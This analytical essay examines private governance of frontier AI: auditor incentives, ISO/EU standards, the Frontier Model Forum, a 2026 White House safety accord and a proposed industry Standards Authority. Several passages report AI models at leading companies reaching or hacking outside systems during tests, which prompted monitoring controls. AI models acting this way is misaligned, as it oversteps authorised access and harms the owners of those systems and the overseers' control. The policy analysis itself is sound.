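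*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

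Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from removing the plant's choice of auditor and how much from repeat measurements or paying auditors for accuracy. It still bears directly on ISO/IEC 42001, because AI firms choose and pay their certifiers, as the plants did their auditors. Accreditation is supposed to keep certifiers honest, but accreditors mostly review procedures and watch some audits, which is a weaker check than measuring the same chimney twice.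 It is also hard to see how to repeat the measurement for a management system, because there is no independent reading to compare with an auditor's judgement that a firm's risk process is adequate. Tests of a model's behaviour can be checked this way, at least in principle, because a second team can run them again.

### Private standards as a second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, recognise most of these weaknesses but still favour private standards. An ideal system would be expert, fast, democratically accountable and cheap to enforce, but they argue that these qualities conflict. Accountability takes time, for instance, and the people who know the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's. They draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who used the term "nirvana" fallacy for rejecting a real institution because it falls short of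 an unattainable ideal. They think it fairer to compare private standards with other arrangements as they actually work, mainly traditional regulation, and they judge private standards better at using expertise, adapting to change, working across borders and allowing several approaches to compete.

Firms have weak incentives to follow voluntary standards, since they can ignore them or pick the least demanding one. Mueller and Yoo value this choice because competing standards let firms and regulators learn which practices work best. They add that governments can support standards without replacing them. But their examples of success include the internet and mobile networks, where firms had a commercial need for common standards. AI developers lack that need, so AI standards require far more government support, such as the presumption of conformity.

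Mueller and Yoo argue that well-designed, open procedures can keep industry capture manageable. Europe gives some grounds for doubt. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It had asked the European Commission which organisations the experts in JTC 21 worked for. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing this, although it relies on those experts to give effect to a law on fundamental rights. The Ombudsman has now asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

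The loss of public accountability is harder to assess because Mueller and Yoo treat the AI Act as an example of the traditional regulation they argue against, although in practice the Act depends on private standards. They acknowledge that a complete analysis would also compare combinations of institutions, and the European combination keeps some public control. The European Commission can refuse to reference a standard, and the European Parliament and member states can object to one afterwards. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work, but they cannot vote, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content once a standard meets the legal conditions.

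Europe's combination of legislation and private standards has been slow, which undercuts one of the main advantages claimed for private standards. The EU took about three years to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it in 2021. More than three years after the Commission first requested standards, CEN and CENELEC had produced one that it could reference. The EU cannot rush them without weakening the consensus procedures that are meant to prevent capture. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has since proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one.

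## Codes written by frontier AI companies

Leading AI developers have also begun to write rules for themselves, outside ISO and the European standards organisations. The Frontier Model Forum is their industry association. Six companies signed the White House accord, a set of promises, in September 2026. Three of them also plan to set up a self-regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. All the companies involved are American, so these arrangements cross borders mainly because people around the world use the models.

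### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees, their representatives make up its board, and it does not lobby. It focuses on severe risks to the public, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

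The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets some substantive conditions for joining. A company must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. But the published criteria include no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them.

The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports cover matters such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The developers' practices they describe are mainly those of Forum members, which the Forum presents as a field-wide perspective. The reports therefore mostly describe existing practice rather than set requirements, and a member that does less breaks no rule. They could gain force later if a regulator or a court treated them as evidence of normal care.

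The Frontier Model Forum's most practical achievement is probably its information-sharing agreement, which the members signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside it. It gave no figures, and the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members hold back.

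Sharing of this kind needs little enforcement, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so each member benefits from hearing about it. A company that delays a release, however, loses business to its rivals, so a code that calls for delays has to give companies some reason to comply.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

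1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and to stop them hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

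The board committee may be the most useful of these. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A committee that hears directly from safety staff can learn of such warnings even when executives dismiss them.

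The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

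Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to apply. Each company writes those standards itself, so two companies could both pass with very different controls, as with ISO/IEC 42001. Each company also picks its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On Cafaggi's account, a contract or membership would make the accord legally binding, but it appears to create neither. US consumer law might fill a small part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission has long acted against companies that break their published privacy promises, and it could act similarly against a company that advertised an audit it never had. However, Duball notes that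 Trump did not name the commission among the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

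The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, by late September the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It still had only a tentative name and no chief executive.

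The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also accredit outside auditors, which could make it useful to the accord's signatories, who need auditors when nobody has yet said who is competent to do the work. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then run the body that approves their own auditors. They could reduce this conflict of interest by letting the Authority assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, roughly as the Gujarat trial did. The Authority's enforcement powers are still undecided.

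The table puts the four questions from the opening section to each arrangement. The answers about what makes companies join are inferences drawn here.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The Forum and its members, whose representatives make up the board | Company leaders, with the White House | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far; no voting rules known |
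| Whom do the rules protect, and can those people act? | The public, which has no seat on the board | The public, which has no role | The public; no role reported |
| What makes companies join? | Information about threats and a say in industry practice | Political pressure after a run of incidents | Reputation, and perhaps the hope of shaping later law |
| What follows a breach? | No published penalty | No penalty; the company's own auditor and board judge its conduct | Undecided |
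| Can a company escape by leaving? | Yes, apart from its financial commitment | Yes | Nothing reported would prevent it |

### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, so its formal structure is much like that of the proposed Authority. But federal law also requires almost every broker that deals with the American public to belong to FINRA, and places it under the supervision of a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can change them, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

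FINRA's penalties have force because membership is compulsory. It can fine or suspend a broker, and a firm that it expels generally loses the right to do business with the public. If the Authority expelled an AI company, the company could keep selling its models. Strict rules could also drive members away. If the Authority required three months of testing before each release, a member could resign because it was losing customers to a faster rival that had never joined. The rules would therefore tend towards whatever the most reluctant of the important members would accept.

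Without public supervision, nobody outside the industry could reject a rule for being too weak. A small developer would also have no public body to appeal to if the Authority adopted a test that only the largest companies could afford. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and the Authority could do the same without legislation. But directors whom the founding companies choose and can replace are a weaker check than an agency with legal powers.

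If Congress required AI companies to join a private regulator, it would probably also have to put that regulator under a public supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, that FINRA, a private regulator, could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that giving a private body unreviewed power to put a company out of business was likely unconstitutional.

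Neither feature guarantees good regulation. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that its staff had missed repeated warnings about the fraud run by the financier Allen Stanford. FINRA missed them despite having far more power than anyone has proposed for the Authority.

### How codes without sanctions have worked

The American chemical industry offers a well-studied precedent. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry faced public anger and the prospect of tighter laws. Its trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and dealing with local communities. Every member had to adopt it, but in its early years it required no outside audit and the association did not expel firms that fell short.

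King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 chemical facilities owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that facilities had to report to the government, weighted them by each chemical's toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

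One explanation is that the code improved dirty firms' reputations while requiring little of them. But firms were not randomly assigned to the programme, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this and found a worse result, estimating that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Both studies measure emissions, so they provide little evidence on whether Responsible Care prevented accidents, which was part of its purpose.

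The ISO 14001 results suggest that outside audits may help even when penalties are weak. The chemical association later made independent certification compulsory. The White House accord is better designed on this point than the early Responsible Care because it calls for an external auditor from the start. The ISO 14001 results apply only partly to the accord, however, because its auditors, unlike those for ISO 14001, have no common standard to work from.

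In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and the security of model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over half. The average for model weight security was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero in that area.

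A company that scored zero disclosed nothing that counted, but it may still have acted on its commitments. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some low scores may also reflect the scope of the promises. Where a commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then released, and some of the 16 companies may never have built such a model. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. It does establish that three years of voluntary promises would be hard for an outsider to verify. The accord has the same weakness, since it contains no clear duty to publish what the auditors find.

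### Seats, penalties and the case for going first

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has put the objection about legitimacy most bluntly. He accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. But Cohere is a competitor, and giving it a say in the rules would only add another company that is subject to them. The people who would suffer from an AI-assisted attack on a hospital or a power grid also have no say, and many of them are not customers who could switch to another company.

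The other main objection concerns enforcement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports Trump's argument that the companies had their own survival at stake and would be "policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can seldom see inside one another's laboratories, and what they learn through the Forum is confidential. The threat to a company's survival is also a poor measure of the harm it might do, because most of the damage could fall on others. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation for that reason.

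Supporters answer first that the companies know the technology best. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial money, mostly from industry, to hire first-rate staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. This is a good argument for industry funding and for putting industry engineers on technical committees, but a much weaker one for industry control, since FINRA uses industry money and expertise under a public supervisor.

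They can also point out that the signatories went from a signed accord to dated commitments in just over two months, whereas SC 42 takes years to produce a standard. The accord was quick partly because it left out the hard question of how safe a model has to be. Even so, an auditor who starts work in January may find problems that auditors would find too late if they waited for a better standard.

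The third reply is that a voluntary code can become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord "a start", and its text allows for later legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono considers the accord a positive step in many ways but notes questions it leaves open. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility and did not suggest that more had to follow.

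Frontier AI companies' voluntary commitments have only sometimes become law. The companies meant their 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress has still not passed such a law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which many of them had earlier promised to do voluntarily. The EU's code of practice also draws on existing company practice. Voluntary codes can thus give legislators something to copy, but they seem less likely to lead to federal law while the president opposes it. His opposition also removes the threat of legislation, which Cafaggi sees as a government's main means of improving a private code.

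### The antitrust difficulty

A safety code is an agreement among competitors, so it risks breaking antitrust law. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed him. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. The subscribers allege that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

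The theory is that customers lose when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, just as they lose when rivals agree on a price. Public statements in favour of a slowdown are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because companies may reach the same view separately. A written code would be much better evidence, because nobody would need to infer an agreement. If the Authority's members agreed in a code to hold back any model that failed a test, the dispute would be about whether that agreement was reasonable.

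Good intentions may not settle that dispute. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lower prices and lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A technical standard that lets companies compete in other ways is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general agreement to slow down, but it is unclear how a court would treat a rule that decides when a product can go on sale.

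Public supervision would also help protect the companies behind the Authority from antitrust liability. In 1963 the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to the New York Stock Exchange after the exchange ordered members to cut their private wires to an outside broker. The SEC had no power to review that order. In 1975 the Court exempted the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC did supervise them. If the companies went ahead without the government, they would give up their best route to a similar exemption.

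The risk also rises with the strictness of the code. Companies can exchange jailbreaks fairly safely but risk more by agreeing on release dates, so cautious lawyers will steer them towards codes that require the least. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance could protect joint testing and incident reporting without excusing an agreement that mainly kept smaller rivals such as Cohere out of the market.
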